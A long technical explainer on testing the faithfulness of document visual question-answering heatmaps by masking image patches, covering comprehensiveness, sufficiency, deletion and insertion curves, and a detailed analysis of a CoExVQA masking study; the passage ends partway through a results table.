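# Testing the faithfulness of a visual question-answering model's heatmap by masking image patches

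## What is a question-relevance heatmap, and when is it faithful?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a plain-language question about an image. In document VQA, the image is a page and the answer is often a short string on it, such as a date, a name or a sum of money. Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020), in *DocVQA*, published a collection of 50,000 questions on more than 12,000 page images, which researchers still use as a test. *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document Visual Question Answering* (2021) describes the pages as business documents such as letters, faxes and reports with tables and charts. People answered 94% of the questions correctly, well ahead of the models of 2020. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, by Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), five large models averaged about 89% on a sample from the collection.

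Some visual question-answering models produce a question-relevance heatmap, which scores each part of the image by its relevance to the question. Laid over the page as colour, the heatmap shows readers where to look when checking an answer, but it may not show which parts of the image the model used. One way to test this is to mask parts of the image inside or outside the marked area, run the model again and see how its answers change.

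Most document models have an image encoder and a text decoder. The encoder divides the page into small tiles, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, the patch embedding. The decoder then writes the answer piece by piece, using the patch embeddings and the words it has already produced. Pix2Struct, a widely used document model, draws the question onto the page image before encoding it, while another model, Donut, feeds the question to the decoder. Information passes between patches inside the encoder, so one patch's embedding can contain information about text elsewhere on the page. A heatmap over patches therefore simplifies what happens inside the model.

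### Where heatmaps come from

Many heatmaps are attributions, which an analyst computes after the model has answered. Grad-CAM, from 2017, is a common example. It computes the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the model's internal features, which measures how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each feature. It then weights the features by these gradients and adds them up into one value for each place in the image. Since a document model writes its answer in several pieces, the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each piece and merge the results. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, warn that Grad-CAM gives no guarantee of highlighting the features behind a prediction. Occlusion, an older method that doesn't use gradients, covers one cell of the image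 at a time and records how far the answer's probability drops. It requires one run of the model per cell.

Attention weights take less computation to obtain, because the model computes them anyway. They set how much of each patch's content passes into the next step. But a patch with a large weight may have little effect on the answer, and some of the largest weights fall on patches that are irrelevant to the question. In one test from *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), the most attended position was inside the target object in only 8 to 17% of images.

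*AnswerMap* (2026) compares heatmap methods by greying out the eight cells that each method scores highest in an 8-by-8 grid and counting how many correct answers change. On questions about text in photographs, this changed 19% of the answers for attention, 49% for occlusion and 53% for the paper's own method, which involves showing the model one strip of the image at a time and asking it whether the queried thing is there. Greying out randomly chosen cells changed 8%. On questions about everyday scenes, attention did no better than random cells (3.0% against 4.5%).

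A concentrated attention map also does not indicate a correct answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan et al., 2026) found a correlation of 0.001 between attention concentration and correctness across three model families. But masking the top 30% of patches still lowered the models' accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, so attention does contribute to their answers.

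A model can also produce a heatmap on its way to the answer and then use it. Souibgui, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *DocVXQA*, built a document model of this kind on top of Pix2Struct. It runs twice for each question:

1. In the first run the model processes the whole page with the question. An added component, the mask head, converts the decoder's output into a relevance score for each part of the page.
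2. The system multiplies the page by these scores, which leaves only the relevant parts visible. The same network then processes the masked page with the same question and gives the answer.

The aim is a mask that is sufficient yet small. Souibgui and colleagues write it as an objective to minimise:

β · I(X; X⊙M) − I(X⊙M; Y)

Here X is the page, M the mask, X⊙M the masked page and Y the correct answer. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The first term penalises a mask that lets too much of the page through, the second rewards a masked page from which the answer can still be worked out, and β sets the balance between them. Calculating the first term directly did not give good results, so the team replaced it with a penalty on the total of the mask values and on abrupt jumps between neighbouring ones. They replaced the second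 term with the usual training loss for correct answers.

When Souibgui and colleagues trained DocVXQA with the answer loss alone, the mask kept the entire page and the model answered 51% of the DocVQA test questions correctly. Adding the penalty on mask size shrank the mask to 2% of the page, mostly the answer text itself, and accuracy fell to 19%. Adding a third term, which pulls the mask towards a relevance map from a separate document-search model called ColPali, brought the mask to 23% of the page and accuracy to 38%. Accuracy was 1% with Grad-CAM masks that kept 18% of the page, and 34% with raw attention masks that kept 38%. The comparison favours DocVXQA somewhat, since its own network, trained on its own masks, answered the questions in every case.

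Such a design ties the answer to the map more closely than an attribution does, because the second run depends on what the mask leaves visible. But the first run receives the whole page, and the mask head works from the decoder's output. The model may therefore already have computed an answer before it produces the mask, and the mask does not show how it reached that answer. CoExVQA, which Indrehus and colleagues built on the same principle, adds a predicted answer box to the heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "[i]nherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise," and this applies to all models of this family.

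### Three claims about one map

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. A faithful heatmap therefore marks what the model used, while a plausible one marks what a person would have marked. It is also easy to confuse either property with a third, which is whether the heatmap marks the evidence anyone would need to answer the question.

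Suppose the question is "What is the total amount due?" A line below the invoice's list of items reads "Total due: 1,240.00", and a payment slip in the footer repeats the sum. The model correctly answers 1,240.00 using the figure on the slip, but its heatmap marks the total line.

This map is plausible, since almost anyone would point to the total line, but it is unfaithful, because the model took the figure from the slip. The total line is enough to answer the question but not necessary, since the slip would do just as well. The mismatch does no harm while the two sums agree. If the slip still showed last month's balance, however, the model would give the wrong sum while the map still marked the right line, and a clerk who trusted the map would have no reason to doubt the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with the example of a judge who sees a risk prediction for a defendant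 together with an explanation. They say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Comparing a heatmap with boxes that people have drawn measures plausibility, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement and human labels kept out of any test of faithfulness. The user study in *DocVXQA* shows how easily plausibility can be mistaken for faithfulness. Forty-two participants rated, among other things, whether a masked page contained what was needed to "fully explain the model's reasoning", and DocVXQA's masks scored highest, at 3.56 out of 5. But the participants had no access to that reasoning, so they could judge only whether the masks made sense to them.

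A model can also answer wrongly when its heatmap marks the right evidence. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which vision-language models fail even though the correct visual evidence is present.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Nobody can observe directly what a model used, so researchers rely on indirect measures. The two best-known come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models that builds on earlier work. Both start from the probability that the model assigns to its own original answer, right or wrong, and both ask how far that probability falls when part of the input goes missing. Let p(whole) be the probability with the full image:

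comprehensiveness = p(whole) − p(image without the marked area)

sufficiency = p(whole) − p(marked area alone)

A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the patches the model used should make it less confident in its answer. It should also have low sufficiency, because those patches alone should be enough to support the answer. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, since a score of 0 is good and a score of 0.6 is bad. Some papers, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), reverse the sign so that higher is better.

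With invented probabilities, the invoice question might give these results for three different maps:

| Area the map marks | p(whole) | p(without the area) | p(area alone) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total line | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Footer slip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.83 | −0.04 |

The plausible but unfaithful map in the top row scores well on sufficiency because the model can read the sum from the total line when it sees nothing else. The map scores poorly on comprehensiveness because masking that line barely changes the probability. Highlighting the footer slip, which the model did use, scores only slightly better because the model can still read the total line when the slip is masked. Duplicated evidence lowers comprehensiveness even for a faithful map, since the probability drops sharply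 only when both copies are masked.

Sufficiency is negative in the bottom row, meaning the model gives its answer a higher probability when it has only the two sums than when it has the whole page, perhaps because subtotals and tax amounts no longer compete with them. DeYoung and colleagues also found negative sufficiency in real measurements, with −0.138 for gradient scores on articles about clinical trials and −0.154 for LIME, another attribution method, on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Both figures come from models that performed poorly on the task. On the clinical articles, even randomly chosen words gave −0.026, which suggests that shortening the text caused part of the effect.

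Comprehensiveness can also be negative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the most attended tenth of the image regions from a VQA model's input. On many questions, the model's confidence in its original answer rose because the removed regions had counted against that answer.

Plausible and faithful maps also differ in practice. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights agreed with human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

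Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each mislead when used alone. If a model ignores the image and answers from the wording of the question, the probability of its answer stays the same whatever is removed from the image. Sufficiency is then exactly 0, so any map gets a perfect score, even a random one. Comprehensiveness is also 0, which is the worst score short of a negative one. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, found this pattern on a large number of questions. The probability fell by less than 0.01 when the model had only the relevant objects, and by less than 0.20 when it had only the irrelevant ones. They therefore proposed a test, FPVG, that checks both conditions on each question.

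Comprehensiveness has a weakness too, because an incomplete map can score well on it. If the answer is the sum of two table cells, a map that marks only one of them may score well, because removing that cell is enough to spoil the answer. A sufficiency test exposes the omission, since the model cannot compute the sum from one cell.

A map that marks the entire page passes both tests, as maps from the first DocVXQA training run would have. The scores are therefore informative only when the marked area is limited in size. DeYoung and colleagues set the limit by keeping only the highest-scoring words, either as many as people mark on average or fixed shares ranging from 1% to 50%.

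For questions about documents, even a small area with a good sufficiency score can be misleading. When Souibgui and colleagues asked their model for the total amount on a page, it gave the correct answer, "$180,000", with the masks from every method except Grad-CAM. They gave this result little weight because the model will give almost any number as the total if that number is all the mask leaves visible.

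How often models answer without using the image depends heavily on the questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six general and medical benchmarks, and four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to training, because when the question already predicts the answer, a model that ignores the image has almost the same loss as one that uses it. In their comparison of five models, average accuracy on a set of medical questions was 41% without the image and 43% with it, while on DocVQA it was 12% without the page and 89% with it. Document models therefore mostly need the page, but these results don't show which parts of it they use.

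## How does a masking test work?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each compare the model's score on the whole image with its score on one masked version. Many masking tests repeat the comparison with more and more patches masked, and plot the score against the share of the image masked. The shape of the curve shows whether the heatmap's ranking of the patches matches the model's behaviour.

### The procedure

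Most of these tests follow the same steps:

1. Run the model on the whole image and record its answer and its heatmap. The heatmap stays fixed from here on.
2. Rank the patches by their heatmap scores, or set a threshold that divides them into an inside set and an outside set.
3. Choose whether to mask the inside (the highest scores) or the outside (the lowest).
4. Choose what to mask, which may be the patch's pixels, its embedding or its heatmap score.
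5. Choose the fill, which is whatever takes the place of the masked content, such as grey, blur, random colours or zeros.
6. Choose the dose, meaning how many patches to mask at each step and when to stop.
7. Run the model again on the same question and score the output, for example by the probability of the original answer or by accuracy over many questions.
8. Compare the score with the unmasked run, and with runs that mask equally many patches at random.

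If the heatmap is faithful, masking patches inside the highlighted region should make the score fall steeply. Masking patches outside it should change the score little until the mask reaches the patches that matter. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes these as a steep and a flat descent.

The choice in step 4 affects how much information the model loses. Blanking the pixels removes a patch's content before the encoder can pass it on to other patches. Zeroing the embedding happens after that exchange, so the model may still find an answer from a masked patch. Masking only the heatmap score leaves all the image content in place, and it makes sense only for models that use their own heatmap. Indrehus and colleagues tested CoExVQA both by masking heatmap scores alone and by masking them together with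 the embeddings. Transformers, the type of network behind most current vision-language models, can also leave patches out altogether, which avoids using a fill that could itself change the answer.

How much of the image to mask depends partly on the available computation, since every step requires another run of the model. In *POLY-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) masked images of 224 by 224 pixels in 224 steps. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, mention studies that stopped after masking 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, on the grounds that a small part of an image often determines its classification.

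### From pixel flipping to deletion and insertion

The method comes from image classification. Its first version flipped single pixels in black-and-white images, hence the name "pixel flipping". Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant square, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They measured the area over the resulting curve:

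AOPC = average of f(x₀) − f(xₖ) over k = 0, 1, …, L

Here x₀ is the intact image, xₖ is the image after k replacements, L is the total number of replacements, and f is the classifier's score for the class it originally chose. AOPC averages the result over all images. If f is a probability, each term is a comprehensiveness score for a marked area of k squares, so AOPC is comprehensiveness averaged over areas of increasing size.

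Samek and colleagues used this measure to compare three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's score backwards through the network, did best on all three. On one collection, gradient-based heatmaps did worse than a random order. They also ran the test with the least relevant squares first, and proposed the area between the two curves as a measure.

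In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the test the form that most later papers use. Their deletion curve tracks the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed, most relevant first. A smaller area under this curve indicates a more faithful heatmap. Their insertion curve tracks the same probability as pixels are restored in the same order to a heavily blurred copy of the image, so a larger area is better. On one standard classifier, heatmaps from their method had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

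According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), heatmaps that pick out a small region sharply score better on deletion, while more spread-out heatmaps score better on insertion because they bring in secondary evidence early. The order in which pixels are removed can also produce contradictory rankings. In one comparison by Blücher and colleagues, Integrated Gradients ranked first of three methods when the most influential parts were removed first, but last when the least influential parts were removed first. Using a different fill for the removed parts reversed both results. They therefore combine the two orders in one score. Englebert and colleagues similarly subtract the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

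The area under a curve also doesn't show the curve's shape. In an experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients had by far the fastest initial fall, but its curve then levelled off. Whether a large area is good depends on the score. *DEX-AR* (2026) adapts both curves to models that write text and uses perplexity, which rises as a model assigns a text a lower probability, so a large deletion area is a good result.

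Yoshikawa and Iwata fine-tuned classifiers using the two areas as a training target, so that the classifiers' heatmaps would score better. A model trained this way should also be tested another way, because it was trained to score well on this test.

### A worked example

Suppose the invoice from the earlier example is divided into a 4-by-4 grid, and the question is again "What is the total amount due?" The heatmap scores, which are invented, are as follows:

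| Part of the page | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letterhead | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| List of items | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Total line | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Payment slip | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

An analyst who masks four patches at a time, most relevant first, starts with the patches that score 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60. These contain both copies of the sum, so the first step hides the model's evidence. If the analyst masks the least relevant patches first, starting with those that score 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, both copies stay visible until the last step.

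With a single question, the answer at each step is simply right or wrong. To get a smoother curve, the analyst repeats the test on 100 questions, each with its own page and heatmap. Accuracy might then develop like this:

| Patches masked | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 80% | 36% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Least relevant first | 80% | 80% | 78% | 70% | 20% |

The area under each curve is the average accuracy along it. With straight lines between the points, the two end points count half:

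- Most relevant first: (80/2 + 36 + 26 + 22 + 20/2) / 4 = 33.5
- Least relevant first: (80/2 + 80 + 78 + 70 + 20/2) / 4 = 69.5

The 36-point gap means the heatmaps separated patches the model needed from those it didn't. If the two areas were equal, the ranking would have made no difference.

A test with a single threshold uses one point from each curve. If the four highest-scoring patches form the inside set, masking the inside lowers accuracy by 44 points, to 36%, and masking the outside lowers it by 10 points, to 70%. These drops correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively, but are measured in accuracy instead of probability.

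The bottom row, read from right to left, is also an insertion curve. Masking the 12 least relevant patches leaves only the four most relevant ones visible on the page, as in an insertion test after its first step. The two curves are identical as long as both tests use the same fill.

### Positive and negative perturbation

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) applied both removal orders to visual question answering in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. They call removal from most to least relevant "positive perturbation" and the reverse "negative perturbation". One of the models they tested was LXMERT, which receives 36 image regions found by an object detector instead of dividing the image into tiles.

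Their heatmap starts from the model's attention weights. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, discards negative values and accumulates the results from layer to layer. The team computed heatmaps for 10,000 randomly chosen questions from the validation part of VQA, a large collection of questions about photographs. They then removed the image regions gradually, in both orders, and measured the area under the accuracy curve:

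| Heatmap | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 63.2 | 51.1 | 12.1 |
| Their earlier method | 61.5 | 52.8 | 8.7 |
| Raw attention | 61.3 | 54.2 | 7.2 |
| Attention combined across layers (rollout) | 58.6 | 57.2 | 1.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.1 | 59.2 | 0.9 |
| New method without accumulation | 60.4 | 60.4 | 0.0 |

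With the new heatmap, LXMERT's accuracy held up well even after the team had removed more than 80% of the regions, least relevant first, leaving about seven. The ranking had evidently kept most of what the model needed near the top, although this was not very difficult, since Chefer and colleagues note that the single top-ranked region is usually enough for an answer. The areas in the least-relevant-first column are also close together, so a flat curve alone is weak evidence of which heatmap is better. Removing the most relevant regions first separates the methods more clearly. In the bottom row, where the order of removal made no difference, the heatmap contained practically no usable information about what the model needed.

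Researchers still use this test. In *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) repeated it on LXMERT with 10,000 questions, once with the most relevant regions masked first and once with the least relevant first, but gave the results "for reference only". They considered their heatmaps more accurate than the scores suggested, especially when the least relevant regions were masked first. They had also found that adding noise to their heatmaps improved the results of a different test, which compares heatmaps with object outlines.

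They doubt the masking scores mainly because of how the heatmaps look, for instance how little of the background they highlight. But a tidy heatmap may be more plausible without being more faithful. A masking test can show whether the model uses the background, which visual inspection cannot do. Englebert and colleagues also favor appearance when they call visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing heatmaps.

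### Answering without the image

LXMERT's accuracy never reached zero, even with all the image regions removed. The model still had the question, and a yes/no question, for example, leaves only two likely answers. Accuracy fell more when Chefer and colleagues removed the question's words and kept the image. With the most relevant words removed first, the area under the accuracy curve was 21.6, compared with 51.1 for image regions.

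More recent models can also do well without images. For every combination of model and benchmark that Asadi and colleagues tested, the accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Some of this ability comes from patterns in the benchmarks. The team trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed both the leading image models and radiologists.

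The accuracy without the image is the floor of a masking test. It limits how far the curves can fall and therefore how far apart the two areas can be. In the worked example, with a floor of 20%, the largest possible gap is 45 points, assuming that masking never raises accuracy. With a floor of 60% it would be only 15 points, so a gap of 12 would be an excellent result. One way to allow for this is to calculate what share of the image's contribution survives a given mask:

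share kept = (accuracy with mask − floor) / (accuracy without mask − floor)

Masking the four patches that the heatmap ranks most relevant lowers accuracy from 80% to 36%. The share of accuracy above the 20% baseline that remains is (36 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 27%. Raw accuracy makes the loss look smaller, since 36% is 45% of 80%.

The floor also depends on how the analyst asks the question. Asadi and colleagues found that a model did markedly worse when they told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they asked as if the image were there. Since a masking test doesn't normally tell the model about the mask, the run that measures the floor shouldn't either. The curves can fall further on document questions, because models answer few of them correctly without the page.

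### Rank order or fixed probability

An analyst can choose a set of patches, such as all those inside the marked area, and mask each one with a fixed probability p instead of removing them in rank order. This tests only how the heatmap divides patches into sets, so a heatmap that ranked the inside patches in exactly the wrong order would get the same result as one that ranked them correctly.

The number of masked patches also varies from run to run. With 100 patches and p = 10%, a run masks 10 patches on average, but usually between 4 and 16. A single run may therefore mask or miss the evidence by chance, so the analyst needs many questions or repeated runs per question to average this out.

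The results depend heavily on how the evidence is distributed. Suppose four patches in the set contain evidence for the answer, and each is masked independently with probability p. If the model needs all four, it keeps the evidence it needs with probability (1 − p)⁴. If any one is enough, the probability is 1 − p⁴. At p = 50% these probabilities are 6% and 94%, and at p = 90% they are 0.01% and 34%. A small fall at a moderate p may therefore mean that the page repeats the evidence, even if the heatmap marks exactly the right patches.

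Random masking also leaves scattered holes, whereas the top-ranked patches often lie next to each other. On a document page, masking the top-ranked patches may cover a whole word that random masking would leave partly legible. Petsiuk and colleagues, who use random masks to build their heatmaps, avoid masking pixels independently because tiny changes can considerably shift a model's confidence. They generate masks on a coarse 7-by-7 grid and enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image.

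For CoExVQA, Indrehus and colleagues masked each patch in the chosen set with a fixed probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. In a further run, they masked the entire set.

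## What happened when patches were masked in a document-reading model?

In May 2026, Indrehus and colleagues published a masking test of CoExVQA. When they masked the patches that ranked high in both the model's heatmap and a map from a separate search model, accuracy fell from 34% to 17%, as expected. Surprisingly, accuracy rose to 36% when they masked all the other patches instead. The masks act on only part of the process by which CoExVQA gets from a page to an answer, so interpreting these figures requires understanding that process.

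### From page to answer

The team built CoExVQA on the base version of Pix2Struct, which DocVXQA also uses. According to Souibgui and colleagues, this network has 282 million parameters and a hidden size of 768, so each patch embedding is 768 numbers. CoExVQA adds three components, which together have 48 million parameters. A question projector produces the heatmap, a gate applies the heatmap to the embeddings, and an answer projector predicts where on the page the answer is.

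With X for the page and Q for the question, the model works as follows:

1. The encoder divides the page into patches, 512 by default, and computes their embeddings: E = Enc(X).
2. The question projector combines the embeddings with the question and gives each patch a relevance score. These scores form the heatmap: H = P_Q(E, Q).
3. The gate adjusts each embedding according to its patch's score: Ẽ = E ⊙ (1 + γ(H)) + β(H).
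4. The answer projector uses the adjusted embeddings and the question to predict the answer box, a rectangle given by four numbers: b = P_A(Ẽ, Q).
5. The system crops the original page to the answer box, and the encoder processes the crop as a new image. The decoder writes the answer from the result: Y = Dec(Enc(crop(X, b))).

In step 3, γ and β are small networks that each turn a heatmap score into 768 numbers. The gate multiplies each feature of the embedding by one plus the corresponding number from γ, then adds the corresponding number from β. A score can therefore strengthen, weaken or shift each feature separately. This technique is called FiLM.

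Steps 1 to 4 only find the answer box. The decoder receives neither the heatmap nor the embeddings from step 1. Indrehus and colleagues chose this design after supplying the true answer box and comparing four ways of confining the decoder to it. Cropping gave 78% accuracy. Blanking everything outside the box and encoding the page again gave 28%, and two methods that reused the original embeddings gave 19% and 16%. Cropping probably does much better because Pix2Struct scales each image to fill its patch budget, so the text in a small crop reaches the encoder at a higher resolution. Encoding the crop as well as the full page roughly doubles the running time.

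When the model had to predict the box itself, accuracy dropped to 34%. On the 4,955 validation questions, the predicted boxes were on average almost 20 times as large as the true ones, yet covered only 37% of the true answer area. Coverage was 70% on questions that the model answered correctly or almost correctly, and 13% on those it got wrong. The team therefore considers locating the answer the model's main weakness.

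Box size also matters. In another training run, boxes about twice as large as the true ones gave only 10% accuracy, and boxes about seven times as large gave 26%. When the team removed the penalty on size, the boxes grew to 334 times the true size and accuracy was 27%. These runs also differed in other settings, so box size may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

To train the answer projector, the team needed to know where each answer was on its page, which DocVQA does not record. They ran text-recognition software on the pages and searched its output for the reference answer to get a box marking its location. In a check of 200 validation examples, about 86% of the boxes were acceptable. If an answer appears twice on a page, as on the invoice from the earlier example, the training box marks only the first copy the search finds.

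### The retriever map

Training also pulls CoExVQA's heatmap towards a retriever map, which the masking test then uses again to choose the patches.

*ColPali* (2024) introduced the kind of search model that produces these maps. ColPali looks for the page that best matches a query, and it works on images of the pages without extracting their text first. It divides each page into a grid of 32 by 32 patches, as *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes, and represents each of the 1,024 patches by 128 numbers. The words of the query get embeddings of the same length. ColPali encodes the query and the page separately and compares them only at the end, a method called late interaction:

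page score = Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨qᵢ, dⱼ⟩

Here qᵢ is the embedding of the i-th word piece (a word or part of one) in the query, dⱼ is the embedding of the j-th patch, and ⟨qᵢ, dⱼ⟩ is their dot product, which measures similarity. The model matches each word piece with its most similar patch and adds up these similarities to get the page score.

For the retriever map, Indrehus and colleagues take the maximum over the words instead:

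map score of patch j = maxᵢ ⟨qᵢ, dⱼ⟩

A patch therefore scores high if it resembles any single word of the question. With invented similarities for the question about the total amount due, the two calculations might look like this:

| Word | Label "Total due" | The sum, 1,240.00 | Column heading "Amount" | Logo | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| total | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| amount | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
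| due | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Map score | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |

The page score is 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.4. The column heading has the highest map score, although it doesn't contain the answer. The sum adds nothing to the page score because it isn't the best match for any of the words. *ColPali* gives a similar, real example of patches matching the words of the question. For a query about the hour of the day with the most electricity generation, the patches containing "hourly" and "hours" closely matched the query word "hour".

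ColPali's training does not correct this, because it rewards the model for ranking the right page above others, not for marking the right place on the page.

CoExVQA's retriever map comes from ColSmol-500M, a smaller model of the same family. Hugging Face's *ColSmolVLM-500M-Instruct* describes its untrained base version as an extension of SmolVLM, a small vision-language model. Indrehus and colleagues resample its patch scores to fit Pix2Struct's grid, which varies with the shape of the page. They then process the map in three steps, because the raw maps were noisy:

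1. They reduce the scores of areas with little variation in brightness or colour, which are mostly blank paper.
2. They normalise the scores across the page to suppress more of the noise.
3. They set the outer 7% of the map to zero, because the retrievers often gave high scores to the edges of the page.

If the 7% applies to each side, the last step removes about 26% of the page area. The team found that this step preserved the documents' content, but letterheads and page numbers are often close to the edge.

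To choose a source for the map, the team compared ColSmol-500M with a larger retriever, ColQwen2.5, and with Pix2Struct's own cross-attention, the weights with which its decoder draws on the patches. They measured how much of the answer area was among the top 30% of patches (recall) and how much of the selected area belonged to the answer (precision). The validation results were as follows:

| Source | Recall, raw | Recall, processed | Precision, raw | Precision, processed |
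|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColSmol-500M | 41% | 77% | 0.96% | 1.40% |
| ColQwen2.5 | 29% | 74% | 0.68% | 1.30% |
| Pix2Struct cross-attention | 42% | 99.9% | 1.08% | 0.73% |

Precision is low throughout because the answers are tiny. The team chose ColSmol-500M because it covered most answers while scoring more than half of the page near zero. They considered cross-attention too closely tied to the answer and wanted a map that also included the context.

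A random 30% of the patches would contain 30% of the answer area on average, so the raw ColQwen2.5 map did no better than chance and the raw ColSmol-500M map did only somewhat better. Most of the 77% comes from the processing, which does not use the question. The retriever map therefore seems to distinguish printed areas from blank ones more reliably than relevant text from irrelevant text.

Even the 77% may be slightly too high. If the number of selected patches stays the same, precision should rise in proportion to recall. For cross-attention, recall more than doubled while precision fell, which suggests that the "top 30%" had grown to include almost the entire page. This probably happened because 93% of the processed scores were close to zero, so many patches tied for a place in the selection. For ColSmol-500M, the same calculation gives a selection of about 39% of the page, but this is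 approximate because the figures are averages over many pages.

Other researchers also have doubts about such maps. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, point out that the similarity between a word and a patch does not show how the patch affects a model's output. They tested ColPali on white images with a single black patch, and its highest score never fell on that patch, although the patch usually ranked near the top. ColPali also had trouble along the borders and in a ring-shaped area near the bottom left corner. It did better on images that looked more like real documents. Souibgui and colleagues, who used a ColPali map as a training target before CoExVQA did, wrote that such maps often fail to match human intuition, and they treated the map as a starting point for their model to refine.

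The retriever map made little difference to how well CoExVQA found answers. In a preliminary experiment without the decoder, the predicted boxes covered 14.4% of the answer area when the map had no weight in training, and 15.6% when it had full weight. The two runs also differed in the starting size of the box, so this small gain may have another cause.

### The masking procedure

Indrehus and colleagues ran the test on the fully trained model with validation questions from DocVQA. They let the model compute its heatmap, interrupted it just before the gate, set the chosen scores to zero and let it continue. In half the runs, they also set the embeddings of the same patches to zero.

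They divided the patches into overlap patches, which rank high in both CoExVQA's heatmap and the retriever map, and remaining patches, which are all the others. The remaining patches include those that rank high in the heatmap but low in the retriever map, so masking them also removes some of the area that the heatmap marks as relevant.

The size of the two sets is uncertain. The team describes the overlap as the "top-k=0.70" of both maps, which could mean the top 70% of patches or only those above the 70th percentile, which is the top 30%. With 512 patches, the possible sizes are:

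| Meaning of "top-k=0.70" | Overlap patches | Remaining patches |
|---|---|---|
| Top 70% of each map | about 205 to 358 | about 154 to 307 |
| Top 30% of each map | 0 to about 154 | about 358 to 512 |

On the first, more literal reading, the overlap patches make up at least 40% of the page. They would also include many patches that are irrelevant according to the retriever map, because only about 41% of its scores are clearly above zero. On the second reading, the remaining patches make up at least 70% of the page. In either case, up to 30% of the page could rank high in the heatmap and still belong to the remaining patches.

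There were 16 masked runs and one unmasked run. The masked runs covered every combination of two sets of patches, four masking probabilities (10%, 50%, 90% and 100%) and whether the embeddings were also masked. No run masked an equal area of randomly chosen patches as a control.

### The results

The following table shows the results when the team masked only the heatmap scores. ANLS gives partial credit for answers that are almost right.

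| Patches masked | Probability | Accuracy | Change in accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.3352 | – | 0.4328 |
| Overlap | 10% | 0.3257 | −0.0095 | 0.4279 |
| Overlap | 50% | 0.3277 | −0.0075 | 0.4242 |
| Overlap | 90% | 0.2892 | −0.0460 | 0.3874 |
| Overlap | 100% | 0.2813 | −0.0539 | 0.3748 |
| Remaining | 10% | 0.3338 | −0.0014 | 0.4320 |
| Remaining | 50% | 0.3340 | −0.0012 | 0.4324 |
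| Remaining | 90% | 0.3265 | −0.0087 | 0.4226 |
| Remaining | 100% | 0.3231 | −0.0121 | 0.4233 |

Masking all the overlap patches reduced accuracy by about 16% of its original value. Masking all the remaining patches reduced it by just under 4%. When the team masked the embeddings as well, the results were:

| Patches masked | Probability | Accuracy | Change in accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
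| None | – | 0.3352 | – | 0.4328 |
| Overlap | 10% | 0.3326 | −0.0026 | 0.4339 |
| Overlap | 50% | 0.3280 | −0.0072 | 0.4264 |
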